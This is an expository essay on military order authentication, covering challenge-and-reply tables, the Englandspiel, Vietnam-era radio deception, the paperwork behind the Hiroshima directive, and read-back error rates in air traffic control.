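# What Military Order Authentication Verifies and What It Cannot

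## What it means to authenticate an order

Authenticating a military order means checking that it is genuine before acting on it. Armed forces have used printed code tables, challenges that only a friendly station should be able to answer, cryptographic signatures and calls to the supposed sender on another line. They also have the receiver read messages back, mainly to catch errors. Most of these methods were developed to detect an enemy posing as a friendly headquarters, and they can work well for that purpose. A successful check shows that an order came through an authorized channel, but not who came up with it or whether the commander whose name it carries gave it any thought.

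A radio operator in an infantry battalion might hear a voice from brigade, the headquarters directly above, ordering the battalion to move to a certain grid reference by nightfall. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Tactical Radio Operations* (2020) requires operators whose radios have no secure device to authenticate orders to change location. They must also authenticate when they suspect an enemy is on the network, report contact with the enemy, come back on the air after a long gap, or send a message to a station that has not answered their call. The Army's reason is that its opponents employ specialists whose only job is to enter radio networks by imitating friendly stations.

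The battalion could reasonably ask five things about the order it has just heard:

1. Does the sender hold the current key, meaning the secret table or number that the army has issued for this purpose?
2. Is the text unaltered?
3. Is the order new, or is someone replaying an old one?
4. May this sender give this order?
5. Who worked out its content, and did the commander consider it?

### What a check can answer

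Authentication in the strict sense tests whether the sender has the key. One definition in the glossary of NIST, the U.S. standards agency, describes authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", so the sender need not be a person. One of the technical definitions NIST lists under "authenticity" goes further and treats any entity with access to the encryption function and its key as the source of authentic data. By that definition, an enemy with a captured key is an authentic source. Armies deal with this by changing keys often and reporting losses, which is why the battalion needs to know that the key is current.

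Only some methods of authentication also protect the text. The brigade operator can prove they have a code table by giving the right two letters, but those letters don't depend on the grid reference, so an operator who misreads a digit will still pass. Other methods, such as digital signatures, compute the authenticator from the message itself, so a changed digit makes the check fail.

Similarly, a fresh random challenge defeats replay, because a recording of yesterday's reply answers a different challenge. An authenticator sent inside the message, with no exchange between the stations, protects against replay only if it includes a time or serial number that the recipient checks.

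A table or cipher alone cannot establish the sender's right to give the order. The battalion also relies on two earlier documents, a signal officer's record of which stations received the key and a separate order that placed the battalion under this brigade. If it trusts both, it can conclude from a correct reply that the voice belongs to a legitimate station on the network. It may not be able to conclude more, because every station on the network may hold the same table, and a supply company could then reply as correctly as brigade headquarters.

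No record shows where the order's content came from. The signal officer who hands out keys knows which headquarters received them, but not what its staff will later send or how they will decide on it. A valid key therefore does not show that the commander approved the order.

This is less of an oversight than it may sound, because the people who designed these checks wanted to stop the enemy from posing as a friendly station on the radio. They had no particular reason to care which officer at brigade had chosen the grid reference, as long as someone at brigade had.

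### The people behind a message

The Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communication Instructions General* (2004), a rulebook shared by Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, defines some of the roles in producing a message. The drafter composes it. The releasing officer, or releasing authority, approves its transmission in the name of the originator, which is always a command, unit or headquarters rather than an individual.

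There are three further roles. An operator transmits the message and supplies the authenticator. A recipient checks it and acts. The author works out what the order should say before the drafter writes it, and may be the commander, a planner on the staff or, in the last few years, an AI system. The Board had no separate word for the author. It defined the text of a message as the part containing "the thought or ideas of the originator", and so attributed the thinking to a headquarters.

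In the battalion's case, a major in the brigade's planning cell may have picked the spot from a map. A captain typed the message, the brigade operations officer released it, and a specialist read it over the radio. In another brigade, the commander might have done everything except read it over the radio. The battalion would hear the same words and the same valid reply in both cases.

Of these people, only the operator needs to use the key, so the check strictly traces the order only as far back as the operator. For the earlier steps, the recipient must rely on the brigade's internal discipline, particularly the rule that operators send only what a releasing officer has released.

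The Board gave the releasing officer eight duties: decide whether the message is necessary (meaning that a letter would not do instead), check its type and addressees, see that the drafter used the right form, see that the text follows the drafting rules, set the security classification, set the precedence (how urgently the message should travel), sign it, and forward it for transmission. A conscientious officer could perform all eight without asking whether the grid reference is a sensible place to put a battalion. Many releasing officers surely do ask, since they are often senior members of the staff, but the release is not evidence that they did.

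### Written orders and the staff

This applies beyond radio. Armies have long had commanders make decisions and staff write the orders. Under the U.S. Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940), the staff was to prepare the details of the commander's plan, turn the decision and plan into orders, and see that the orders reached the troops.

The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) set out the process in much more detail. The staff developed several possible courses of action, played each through against an officer acting as the enemy, and compared the results. It then briefed the commander and recommended one. If the staff could not agree, the chief of staff chose which to recommend. The commander could accept the recommendation, modify it, substitute something else, or reject every option and have the staff start again. Once the commander had settled on a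 course of action, the staff wrote the order.

So the commander had a real choice, though usually among options that other people had developed. A common aid was a matrix that scored each option against weighted criteria. In the Army's worked example, the two options score 11 and 10, using weights that the chief of staff estimates and the commander adjusts or approves. The Army warned commanders against relying on such totals because they rest on subjective judgments. The Army also had recorders take notes during the war game so that the staff could write part of the order before planning was complete. Parts of a finished order might therefore have been written before the commander made the decision they carry out.

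Commanders reviewed and approved orders before the staff distributed them, unless they had delegated that authority. They normally did not sign the attachments, although the Army told them to review these before signing the main order. The attachments contain most of the detail, including target lists, routes, supply arrangements, and rules of engagement.

In the signature rules, "authentication" has a second sense. The commander or an authorized representative signed the original, which stayed in the headquarters' files. A representative who signed added "For the Commander". If the commander signed, the order needed no further authentication. If not, it still carried the commander's last name and rank, and below them the word "OFFICIAL" with the name and position of an authenticator, an officer who vouched for the document. The Army's own manual has such a block on its opening pages, with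 the name of General Raymond Odierno, then chief of staff, above "Official" and the name of Gerald O'Keefe, an administrative assistant, below it. The block does not indicate that either man wrote the manual's annex formats.

A battalion commander who received such an order could tell that the headquarters endorsed it. Someone who knew the system could guess which staff section had drafted which annex, because the Army assigned each one to a particular officer. But the document did not show whose idea the plan was or how long the commander had spent on it. The best evidence of that came from briefings. The Army asked commanders to brief subordinates in person where possible, and to hold a confirmation briefing straight afterwards. A subordinate who can question the commander will soon find out how well the commander knows the plan. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has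 since replaced the chapter and appendix that contained these rules.

For ordinary purposes, it seems to matter little who drafted an order. The commander answers for it either way, and a subordinate mostly needs to know that an accountable person has adopted it. This is presumably why armies have tolerated anonymous staff work for so long. But this reasoning assumes that whoever adopts an order has actually considered it, which neither the authenticator's name nor the radio operator's code letters can confirm.

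### The directive to bomb Hiroshima

The directive of 25 July 1945, which ordered the U.S. Army's strategic air forces to drop the first atomic bomb, is a well-documented case. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American nuclear launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the paperwork. On 22 July the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, told his deputy, Thomas Handy, to prepare a draft directive to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded those air forces. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wrote the draft, and Handy cabled it to Marshall on 24 July. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it without changes, Marshall told Handy, and Handy sent the directive to Spaatz on the 25th.

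The wording had already changed by then. Groves's plan of operations, reproduced by the National Security Archive (1945), has a tentative version attached that lists three target cities in order of priority: Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata. The War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945) lists four without ranking them, adding Nagasaki, where the second bomb fell on 9 August. Spaatz could not have learned from the memo who had added Nagasaki.

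According to OSTI's *Handy to Spaatz*, a page from the U.S. Energy Department's online history of the Manhattan Project, Handy was acting chief of staff because Marshall was with President Harry Truman at the Potsdam Conference. The letter records that Marshall and Stimson had approved the order. Spaatz thus had a dated document from an office entitled to command him. A modern digital signature would have proved that the text came from Handy and that nobody had tampered with it, but Spaatz would still have had to take Handy's word that Marshall and Stimson had approved the order. Groves, who wrote the order, does not appear in the authorization.

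Nor does Truman, and his part is still in dispute. An introductory note to *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (1945), a transcription on a Willamette University website, states that Truman and Stimson approved the order at Potsdam. Knight-Boyle concludes from the cables that Truman was not involved in producing it. Prologue Magazine, the journal of the U.S. National Archives, cites his diary as a sign that he had decided to use the bomb by 25 July. People sometimes take a handwritten note, "release when ready", for his written approval of the bombing. The magazine explains that the note is genuine but authorized a press statement.

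These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a president can decide to use a weapon without ever seeing the order that sends it. The cables are probably the safest guide to who handled the directive, but they are little help in judging whether Truman really considered the matter. Knight-Boyle notes that in April Truman had read a memorandum by Groves that took the bomb's use against Japan for granted, and that some historians think he inherited the decision more than he made it. She adds that he could have stopped the bombings and chose not to. Historians still disagree even with the drafts, the cables, a diary and a memoir to work with, while Spaatz had only one letter.

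### Why soldiers act on an authenticated order

The battalion with its grid reference has less information than Spaatz did, but it will still move, partly for practical reasons. Brigade can see things that the battalion cannot, such as a neighbouring unit in retreat or an artillery strike due on the battalion's current position, and may have no time to explain. If units waited to be persuaded, the army would be slow and they would get in each other's way.

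Under the U.S. Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, obeying a manifestly unlawful order is likewise no defence to the crimes the court tries. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

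A soldier applies that limit mainly by looking at what the order requires. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly illegal, however well authenticated it is and whoever thought of it. An order to move to a grid reference is not objectionable on its face. If the code letters are right and the battalion does belong to this brigade, the order is presumed lawful, whether the brigade commander chose the spot after an hour over the map or approved a list of moves without reading it.

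## Security checks and challenge-and-reply tables, 1940s to 1970s

A battalion that checks a radio order from brigade assumes that the operator at the other end has not been captured. Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents into occupied Europe during the Second World War to organize sabotage and resistance, could not assume this. The Germans hunted for its agents' transmitters, and an operator they caught might give up his code and send whatever they told him to. SOE therefore also gave each operator a security check, which was one or two deliberate mistakes that he made in every message under a scheme known only to him and London. If the mistakes were missing, London had to assume that the Germans had captured him.

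A message that deciphered properly showed only that the sender had the agent's code, and that sender might be a German. The security check was meant to show whether the agent had been captured. It could work even after he gave up his code, provided he kept the check from his interrogators. TracesOfWar's *England game*, an account of the German operation against British agents in the Netherlands, describes an agent who did this. Willem van der Reyden, who worked for MI6, Britain's secret intelligence service, was arrested in February 1942. He told the Germans a great deal and gave them his code, as his instructions allowed. But when they had him send a message, he left out the check, and MI6 broke off contact.

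### The Englandspiel

SOE had the same warning a few weeks later and missed it. Hubert Lauwers, a wireless operator, had parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. An informer gave Lauwers away, and the Germans captured him on 6 March 1942. They forced him to transmit, but he was confident that London would notice that his security check was wrong. *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), which drew on newly released SOE records, reports that London instead told him to expect another agent, who was captured on arrival on 27 March. More agents followed with more radios, and by April 1943 the Germans controlled 18 channels to London. London also radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", which revealed to his captors that such checks existed.

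The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game. Its chief planner, Hermann Giskes of German military intelligence, invented a resistance movement so convincing that the British, in a memo of May 1943, credited it with 62 cells and some 420 men. By October 1943 SOE had sent 56 agents, and the Germans had met 43 on arrival. Only eight of the 56 survived. The Germans executed 36 at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. The Royal Air Force lost 11 aircraft on the supply flights.

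Stupidity probably explains a good deal of this, but the check also had a weakness that made it easy to ignore. Free agents were often tired or frightened, and some of them presumably forgot their checks too. Suppose a free agent forgets the check in one message out of five, while a captured agent always leaves it out. Each missing check then multiplies the odds of capture by five. If London had begun with a 5% suspicion, one missing check should have raised it to about 21%, which is worrying but perhaps not enough to abandon a man. Three in a row should have raised it to about 87%.

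That last figure assumes each lapse is independent of the others. If some agents never picked up the habit of using the checks, a long run of missing checks is little more informative than one. London's reminder to use the checks suggests it thought it was dealing with such an agent, but it could still have tested that assumption. According to Lashmar and Staerck, SOE's post-mortem found that the head of the Dutch section had ignored serious doubts raised as early as July 1942. It complained of a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

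The CIA's *Agent Radio Operation During World War II*, an anonymous article, describes how base-station operators came to know agents by their touch on the Morse key. They could often tell when an agent was in trouble or when an enemy operator had taken over. Recognizing an agent's touch would have been less helpful with Lauwers, who sent the messages himself.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later described a better test. He had noticed that the Dutch messages, unlike those from other countries, contained no coding errors, and he suspected that professionals were preparing them. He sent the Netherlands a deliberately garbled message that an ordinary agent would have been unable to decipher, and the reply showed that somebody had deciphered it. Marks already knew that the sender had the right code, but he wanted to learn who was using it. He reported his suspicions in January 1943, but SOE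 took months to act on them.

Proof came from two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, who escaped in August 1943. Giskes tried to discredit them by radioing, as if from another agent, that they had changed sides. On 1 April 1944 he ended the radio game with a mocking farewell to London. The British still detained both men for security reasons from 27 May to 20 June 1944, according to Hansard (1953), the parliamentary record. A minister also told Parliament that Lauwers, who had done what SOE asked of a captured operator, had not been a traitor.

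### How a challenge-and-reply table works

Ordinary military units needed only to know, within seconds, whether a voice on the radio belonged to a friendly station. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973) explains how the American forces checked this. It consists of lectures that David Boak, an official of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave to new employees of the agency, which produces codes for those forces. Boak distinguished two forms of authentication. In challenge and reply, stations in contact question each other. In message authentication, the message itself carries something to show that it is genuine.

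In challenge and reply, both stations hold the same printed table, a grid of scrambled letters with an index column on the left. The challenger picks two letters at random. The other station finds the first letter in the index column, moves along that row to the second, and replies with the letter directly below it. In *Authentication Table*, a page of a U.S. Army training course, the reply to Charlie X-ray is India, and the reply to Delta Lima is Kilo. An operator with the table can reply almost at once, while an intruder has to guess.

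Under the Army's rule, the station that receives a call makes the first challenge, and a caller who wants to authenticate has to say so and invite one. If an enemy operator calls station A and A challenges him with Charlie X-ray, he might call station B, pretend to be A, and put the same challenge to B to get an answer he can pass back. The rule prevents this because B challenges him before answering anything.

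If the reply takes longer than 15 seconds, the challenger issues a new challenge. An enemy could still try to get the reply from B by answering a call B made to someone else, since the called party can challenge first, but that call would have to come within the 15 seconds. The limit also leaves him little time to search his notes for a reply he has overheard before.

Boak told his students that asking for the authentication of Alfa Bravo means asking how Alfa Bravo enciphers. Anyone listening hears the plain letters and their cipher equivalent together, which is what a codebreaker wants. A table with all 26 letters in both positions has 676 possible challenges. An enemy who has recorded the replies to 60 different challenges can answer the next random one about 9% of the time, and may do better if he can reconstruct parts of the grid from the pattern of replies. The defence was to change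 tables often. One sheet in Boak's lectures covers only the hours from 1800 to 2359, so anything an enemy learned about it was out of date by midnight.

### Stations that cannot answer

Challenge and reply does not work when the recipient must stay silent. A headquarters may order a network to stop transmitting so that the enemy cannot locate it, and then need to send it an order. For these cases the Army had transmission authentication, its radio form of message authentication. Each station had a list of letter pairs in numbered columns, and the signal staff could assign columns to particular senders. The sender read out the next unused pair at the end of the message, for instance as "Authentication is Hotel Foxtrot". Every station on the network then crossed that pair off and treated any later use of it as an attempted intrusion.

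Crossing off used pairs prevents replay, but a station can cross off only the pairs it hears. A station that was out of range, or whose operator was changing a battery, will still list Hotel Foxtrot as unused. An enemy who heard the original message can then send that station a different order with the same two letters. Boak described the same problem with one-time codes in general. A user can know which groups others have used only if everybody listens to everybody all the time, and in his experience that did not often happen.

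Boak also wanted message authentication to stop an enemy from changing the addresses on genuine messages it had intercepted so that the wrong people act on them. A pair of letters from a list, such as Hotel Foxtrot, offers little protection against this because it is valid whatever address comes before it.

### Guess factors: TRITON, PELE and BAMBOO TREE

The main American authentication table of the early 1970s was TRITON, which ships, aircraft and ground forces used worldwide. Its replies were two letters long, which gave 676 possibilities. The table's structure allowed up to 12 correct replies to a given challenge, so an enemy who guessed could have a 12 in 676 chance of being right, or about 1 in 56. Boak called this the guess factor. NSA planned to replace TRITON in 1974 with PELE, which had single-letter replies and a guess factor of 1 in 26.

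NSA was thus about to issue a table that was twice as easy to beat by luck. Boak thought this was right because units were not using TRITON much, as it was too intricate, and he expected them to use PELE far more. He held that a perfect system is no more secure than no system if it is too complicated for people to use.

Let *u* be the share of intruders whom operators challenge, and *g* the guess factor. An intruder gets through if nobody challenges him or if he guesses correctly, so the table stops a share *u*(1 − *g*) of intruders. The value of 1 − *g* is 664/676 for TRITON and 650/676 for PELE, so PELE stops more intruders if operators use it over about 2.2% more often than they used TRITON. If use doubled from 30% to 60%, the share of intruders stopped would rise from 29% to 58%. This calculation ignores what an eavesdropper can learn from the replies, and a clever intruder would look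 for operators who never challenge. But the margin is wide enough that Boak's conclusion looks safe.

There was plenty of evidence that people would leave good systems unused. *Working Against the Tide* (Wolfe, Schmidt and Thompson, 1970), a secret history of American communications security in Vietnam, describes an Army monitoring team's visit to the U.S. advisers there in 1960. The advisers had one-time pads, which make a message practically unbreakable if used correctly, but some had not used theirs once in their entire tour.

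An operator who wants more assurance than PELE offers can challenge twice. An intruder's chance of guessing both replies is 1 in 676, far lower than his chance against a single TRITON challenge. A second challenge also helps with DRYAD, a similar sheet that the American forces used both for authentication and for enciphering short numbers such as map coordinates. DRYAD has 25 rows, each with the letters A to Y in random order, so a blind guess succeeds 1 time in 25 against one challenge and 1 time in 625 against two. But two challenges expose twice as much of the sheet to anyone listening.

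A repeated challenge can also help an intruder. Under the Army's rules, an operator who got a wrong reply was to challenge again with different letters. This allows for honest operators who misread tables or mishear letters. But an intruder who needs only one correct reply in two attempts against PELE has a 51 in 676 chance, or about 1 in 13. It would be safer to require two correct replies from anyone who has just given a wrong one.

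Boak's last example was BAMBOO TREE, a set of one-time cards for authentication between pilots and ground stations. Since each authenticator worked only once, an eavesdropper gained nothing by collecting them. But the cards were hard to administer, because someone had to assign a small batch to each pilot for each day's flying, and the ground stations had to keep track of who had what. Pilots could not authenticate one another, because each would have needed everybody else's cards and the time to search through thousands of them.

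Boak calculated that if every station on a network has its own one-time code for sending, and every other station needs a copy, 20 stations need 400 books and 100 stations need 10,000. He conceded that most authentication systems designed over several decades had been slow, insecure or limited to very small networks. BAMBOO TREE was limited to a small network, TRITON was too slow for many of its users, and the agency gave up some security with PELE.

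### Imitative deception in Vietnam

In Vietnam, operators so often failed to ask for authentication that the enemy seldom had to guess at a reply. *Counterinsurgency Lessons Learned No. 64*, issued by the U.S. military command in Vietnam on 15 September 1967, describes a series of cases in which the Viet Cong or North Vietnamese entered allied communications and posed as friendly stations. It mentions only two in which anyone asked the intruder to authenticate.

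In one case, a caller using the call sign LIMELIGHT asked a station called LITTLE JOE ALFA what time the helicopters would leave in the morning. The operator said 0730, apparently without asking for authentication. He later saw from his schedule that he had given the wrong time and called LIMELIGHT to correct it. The real LIMELIGHT replied that its transmitter had been off all night. Two days later the impostor called again with more questions. This time the operator asked for authentication, and the impostor could not provide it.

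The other challenge came from a U.S. Navy ship on coastal patrol. A station claiming to be an aircraft offered the ship a possible target and asked if the ship was a patrol vessel. The ship asked for authentication five times and got no answer.

Most of the more dangerous incidents involved no authentication. Near Di Linh in February 1967, an adviser with South Vietnamese troops radioed for artillery support. Soon afterwards a second caller, supposedly from the same team, asked the gunners to shift their fire to another grid reference. The adviser was wounded and could not use his radio, but the team's senior adviser happened to overhear the second call, looked up the new coordinates and found that they were his own position. He reported the deception and asked the gunners to keep firing at the original target.

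Nobody had used authentication or a code in either call. Challenging only the first caller would not have stopped the intruder, because the first caller was genuine and the intruder joined a conversation already under way. The gunners would have had to authenticate the correction as well as the request. In the middle of a battle, it must be tempting to skip the second check when what sounds like the same man calls a minute later.

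On 26 March 1967, a convoy in Ninh Thuan requested an airstrike on a suspected Viet Cong position. Someone broke in, claiming to be the district chief, and warned that friendly troops were in the area. No one asked him to authenticate. The command cancelled the airstrike, and the Viet Cong ambushed the convoy. The real district chief had not sent the message. The trick exploited people's urge to stop bombs from falling on their own side before checking whether the warning is real. The enemy used similar calls to get artillery to cease fire.

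A South Vietnamese patrol did better on 11 December 1966. A caller using the proper call signs of the district headquarters ordered it by radio to move to a certain grid reference. The patrol did not ask for authentication either, but its leader had doubts, sent a runner to headquarters, and learned that nobody there had issued the order. The command believed that the Viet Cong had meant to draw the patrol into an ambush.

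A runner was slow, and the enemy could intercept him. In some respects he was still a better check than a challenge-and-reply table, because he could ask headquarters whether it had sent a particular order. Armies have since developed faster ways to confirm an order over a second channel.

Intruders also learned to avoid being challenged. On 8 January 1967 someone asked the command post at Camp Holloway, a base at Pleiku, to fire high explosive at a target point near one of its own patrols. The caller signed off before anyone could challenge him. The command post contacted the patrol and learned that it was inside the target area and had not made the request.

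Wolfe and colleagues report that the Army's communications security unit in Vietnam listed 73 known attempts to deceive U.S. Army units between January 1964 and July 1967, of which 23 were at least partly successful. On six occasions the enemy diverted allied fire onto friendly positions, and the Americans lost at least eight helicopters to the deceptions. If operators had challenged all 73 intruders once, and the intruders had guessed at random, about three would have got past PELE and about one past TRITON. Some of the attempts probably left no chance for a challenge, so the real improvement would have been smaller. Still, the difference of about two intruders between the tables is small compared with the 23 attempts that at least partly succeeded.

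The lessons paper concluded that authentication was by far the most effective single measure against imitative deception. This seems right, but the paper's cases are weaker evidence than they look, because an intruder who answered a challenge correctly would have passed for a friendly station, and the command might never have found out. Boak's lectures quote an Air Force summary according to which the number of deceptions that succeeded unnoticed could not be estimated. The best reason to think that few intruders had the tables comes from Wolfe and colleagues, who found no evidence that the enemy was reading approved American ciphers, apart from an occasional manual system that its users had misused.

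Soldiers had reasons for not challenging each other. Colonel Tom Nicholson, signal officer of the 1st Cavalry Division in 1965 and early 1966, told Wolfe that his division had once changed all its call signs for security. The confusion disrupted operations, and the division went back to the old ones. In some areas any soldier could summon a medical helicopter by calling DUSTOFF on a frequency everyone knew. Nicholson accepted that the enemy might be listening, but pointed out that the arrangement saved many lives. He also said he knew of no case in which poor communications security had helped the enemy. That is hard to reconcile with the list of 73 incidents, although most of them seem to date from after he left the post.

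Authentication could work very well when a commander was suspicious and had time to investigate. On 6 January 1968, in Tay Ninh Province, a man with what seemed to be an Australian accent joined the radio network of an American battalion. He used its call sign, followed normal procedure and claimed to belong to an Australian unit just ahead. When the Americans challenged him, he was evasive and did not know the authentication code. Lieutenant Colonel John Henchman, the battalion commander, told his operator to keep the man talking. Henchman established through other communications that there were no Australians in the province, then shelled the places the man might be transmitting from. The exchange lasted nearly ten hours, while the battalion ran its operations over other networks.

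### When the enemy holds the key or the telephone

Boak thought that networks with good cipher machines largely did not need a separate authentication table. He reasoned that if a message deciphered properly, its sender must have had the key, and that nobody would have the key "unless he was one of ours". From 1974, theorists began to work out mathematically exactly when proper decipherment shows that the sender had the key. The Englandspiel is a plain counterexample to Boak's assumption that only his own side would have it, because for two years SOE received messages in its own codes from radios that the Germans controlled.

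Much of Boak's course was about limiting the damage when keys went missing. NSA replaced most keys and codes every 24 hours and a few every six hours. It issued each one only to units that needed to talk to each other, and it replaced lost keys early. In 1965 a courier aircraft crashed with about a ton of code material on board. Boak considered the effect on security negligible because NSA never put the missing material into use.

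These precautions make it safer to infer from a valid key that the sender is friendly, but the inference still fails if the enemy has obtained a current key and nobody has noticed. The aircraft crash was harmless because NSA knew about it. The loss of the Dutch radios was so damaging because London didn't know about it, or would not believe it, and kept supplying the Germans with new agents and codes.

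The Viet Cong had some success even without a current key. In a captured document that Boak read to his class, a Viet Cong unit reported taking a radio and using it to work out the procedures and schedule of the posts that used it. The unit listened in, wasted the operators' time with repeated questions and sometimes called artillery down on the operators' own side. According to the document, the shelling also made units suspicious of one another and restricted their use of artillery. The Viet Cong therefore also benefited when gunners distrusted genuine requests.

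The attack on the American air base at Da Nang needed less preparation. According to Wolfe and colleagues, the Viet Cong killed a guard without anyone noticing, picked up his telephone and briefly reported, in English, an attack at the far end of the base. The other guards rushed there, and the Viet Cong attacked as planned and met little resistance. The attack caused around $15 million in damage. The NSA's *History Today* (2014), a short internal article, gives much the same account and says the equipment belonged to a captured guard post.

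Nobody at Da Nang asked the caller to authenticate, so the incident does not show an enemy defeating a challenge-and-reply table. The guards seem to have treated the telephone line itself as proof of the caller's identity, since a call from that post had always come from the man on duty there. A challenge might well have exposed the caller, unless the dead guard had been carrying a current table and one of the attackers knew how to read it.

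A false call to Camp Holloway failed in January 1967, even though the guards thought the caller sounded exactly like Vega, the commander of the relief. The caller said that hot food was on its way and asked how many guard bunkers there were and how many men were in each. One guard started to answer, but another told him not to, because Vega ought to know the numbers already. Boak observed that deceivers often have this problem because they need the victim to do something that helps the enemy. Such a request tends to look odd or dangerous to the victim, who will then double-check if he can. The caller at Da Nang, by contrast, reported an attack on an air base in a war zone, just as a real guard would have done.

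## Reading an order back, 1950s to today

A battalion that has challenged brigade and heard the right reply may still go to the wrong place if its operator writes down 9 when brigade said 5. Armies guard against this with read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender listens for mistakes.

The allied voice procedure dates from about 1951, and by 1956 NATO had French equivalents for its standard words, including COLLATIONNEZ for READ BACK. The current rules are in the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016). A sender who wants a read-back says READ BACK right after the call signs, and can ask for only part of the message, as in READ BACK GRID. The receiver says I READ BACK and repeats what the sender asked for. If the repetition is right, the sender answers CORRECT. If not, the sender says WRONG and gives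 the right version, the receiver repeats it, and the sender says CORRECT.

Without a read-back, the receiver usually just says ROGER, meaning they believe they have the whole message. In one of the Board's own examples, a station receives an order to proceed to Hong Kong at 1800 and asks for the opening words again. The sender repeats the time as "Eight Zero Zero", without the "One", and the receiver answers ROGER. The omission is presumably a misprint, but on a real network the receiver might have the wrong hour, and the sender would not know from the ROGER. Reading the time back would have given the sender a chance to notice.

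A sender who calls a whole network can tell one station to read the order back while the others stay silent, then acknowledge. This saves time, but the sender checks only one station's copy. The others can compare their copies with what they hear, but the sender has to trust that they did.

Some stations must not reply at all. The sender tells them DO NOT ANSWER, transmits the whole message twice and authenticates it. The repetition, like read-back, only helps the receiver get the text right. An impostor who orders a patrol into an ambush can ask for the grid reference to be read back and answer CORRECT as convincingly as a real brigade operator. Read-back could have helped the false caller near Di Linh, who tried to move artillery fire onto an adviser's position, by confirming that the gunners had copied his coordinates correctly.

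### Fire missions and air strikes

Artillery depends heavily on read-back because the observer can usually see the target and the gun crews cannot. The observer radios a request to a fire direction centre, which works out how to aim the guns and reads the request back.

Suppose an observer sees an enemy mortar at grid 485617, and his own company is 400 metres east of it, at 489617. He sends the right grid, but the operator at the centre mishears the 5 as a 9, writes 489617 and reads it back. The observer says WRONG and repeats 485617. The operator reads that back, the observer says CORRECT, and the guns fire at the mortar.

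Suppose instead that the observer misreads his map, writes 489617 in his notebook and sends it. The operator hears it correctly and reads it back. The observer compares it with his notebook and says CORRECT, and the guns fire on his own company. Everyone has followed the procedure, but read-back only compares the text received with the text sent, and the two were identical.

Hearing the grid again can prompt the observer to recheck the map, and some observers will spot the mistake. But it is safer for the centre to plot each target on a map that shows friendly positions, because that map does not depend on the observer's notebook. A similar map check exposed the false request at Di Linh.

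In close air support, aircraft attack an enemy who is near friendly troops. A controller, usually on the ground, gives the pilot a briefing of nine numbered lines. *JP 3-09.3*, the U.S. joint manual on the subject, requires a spoken or digital read-back of line 4, the target's elevation, and line 6, its location. The pilot must also read back any restrictions the controller has set, such as a direction of attack. The manual does not require a read-back of the other lines, which include the target's description and the position of friendly troops, so a misheard word there is more likely to go unnoticed.

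*Close Air Support*, a U.S. Marine Corps manual, includes a NATO briefing form with ten mandatory items, three of which the pilot must read back. Authentication happens in a separate briefing, when the aircraft first checks in with the controller. A pilot who follows both forms first checks who is speaking, then uses the readback to check whether they heard the target correctly.

### How often read-back fails

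The detailed measurements come from civil air traffic control, where researchers can replay recordings of thousands of routine exchanges. *Chapter 2. General Control*, part of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, requires them to make sure that anything a pilot reads back is correct.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered traffic between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) again covered traffic between airports.

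| Study | Recordings | Instructions | Wrong read-backs | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | 47 hours, eight en route centres | 3,576 | 27 (0.76%) | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | 48 hours, eight approach-control facilities | 9,409 | 81 (0.86%) | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, 2017 | 10 hours from June 2016, one en route centre | 1,169 | 9 (0.77%) | 2 (22%) |

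The rate of wrong read-backs is stable at a little under 1%. The share of those errors that controllers missed varies much more, partly because the numbers are small. Two misses out of nine are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 60%. But the difference between 3 misses out of 27 and 32 out of 81 is probably too large to be chance. At the approach facilities, about one instruction in 290 ended with a wrong read-back that nobody corrected, compared with about one in 1,200 in the first en route study.

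Controllers seem to miss some types of readback error more often than others. Approach controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more easily because they routinely assign the same ones. In one exchange, a controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and reduce speed to 210. The pilot read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading, and the controller did not notice. A grid reference is probably more like a heading than a frequency, since an observer sends a new one for each target and almost any digits look plausible.

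Longer messages also led to more errors. Pilots made errors in 0.7% of their read-backs of approach messages with one piece of information and in 3.6% with five, although the rate fell again for the longest messages. In the 1993 study, instructions with five or more pieces made up only 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. These results are a good argument for sending a long order in parts. The Board limits any one transmission to 20 seconds, mainly so that stations with urgent traffic can break in, but the limit may also improve accuracy.

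These rates depend on what the researchers counted as an error. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, applied a stricter standard to 51 hours of busy traffic recorded at five en route centres in 2006. They classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. In most of these, pilots had left something out, and only about 4% of all responses contained a wrong or transposed item. Even that 4% is about five times the rate in the earlier studies, perhaps because the traffic was heavier and the scoring finer. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023), a paper on speech recognition for air traffic control, cites earlier estimates ranging from one communication in a hundred to one in sixteen.

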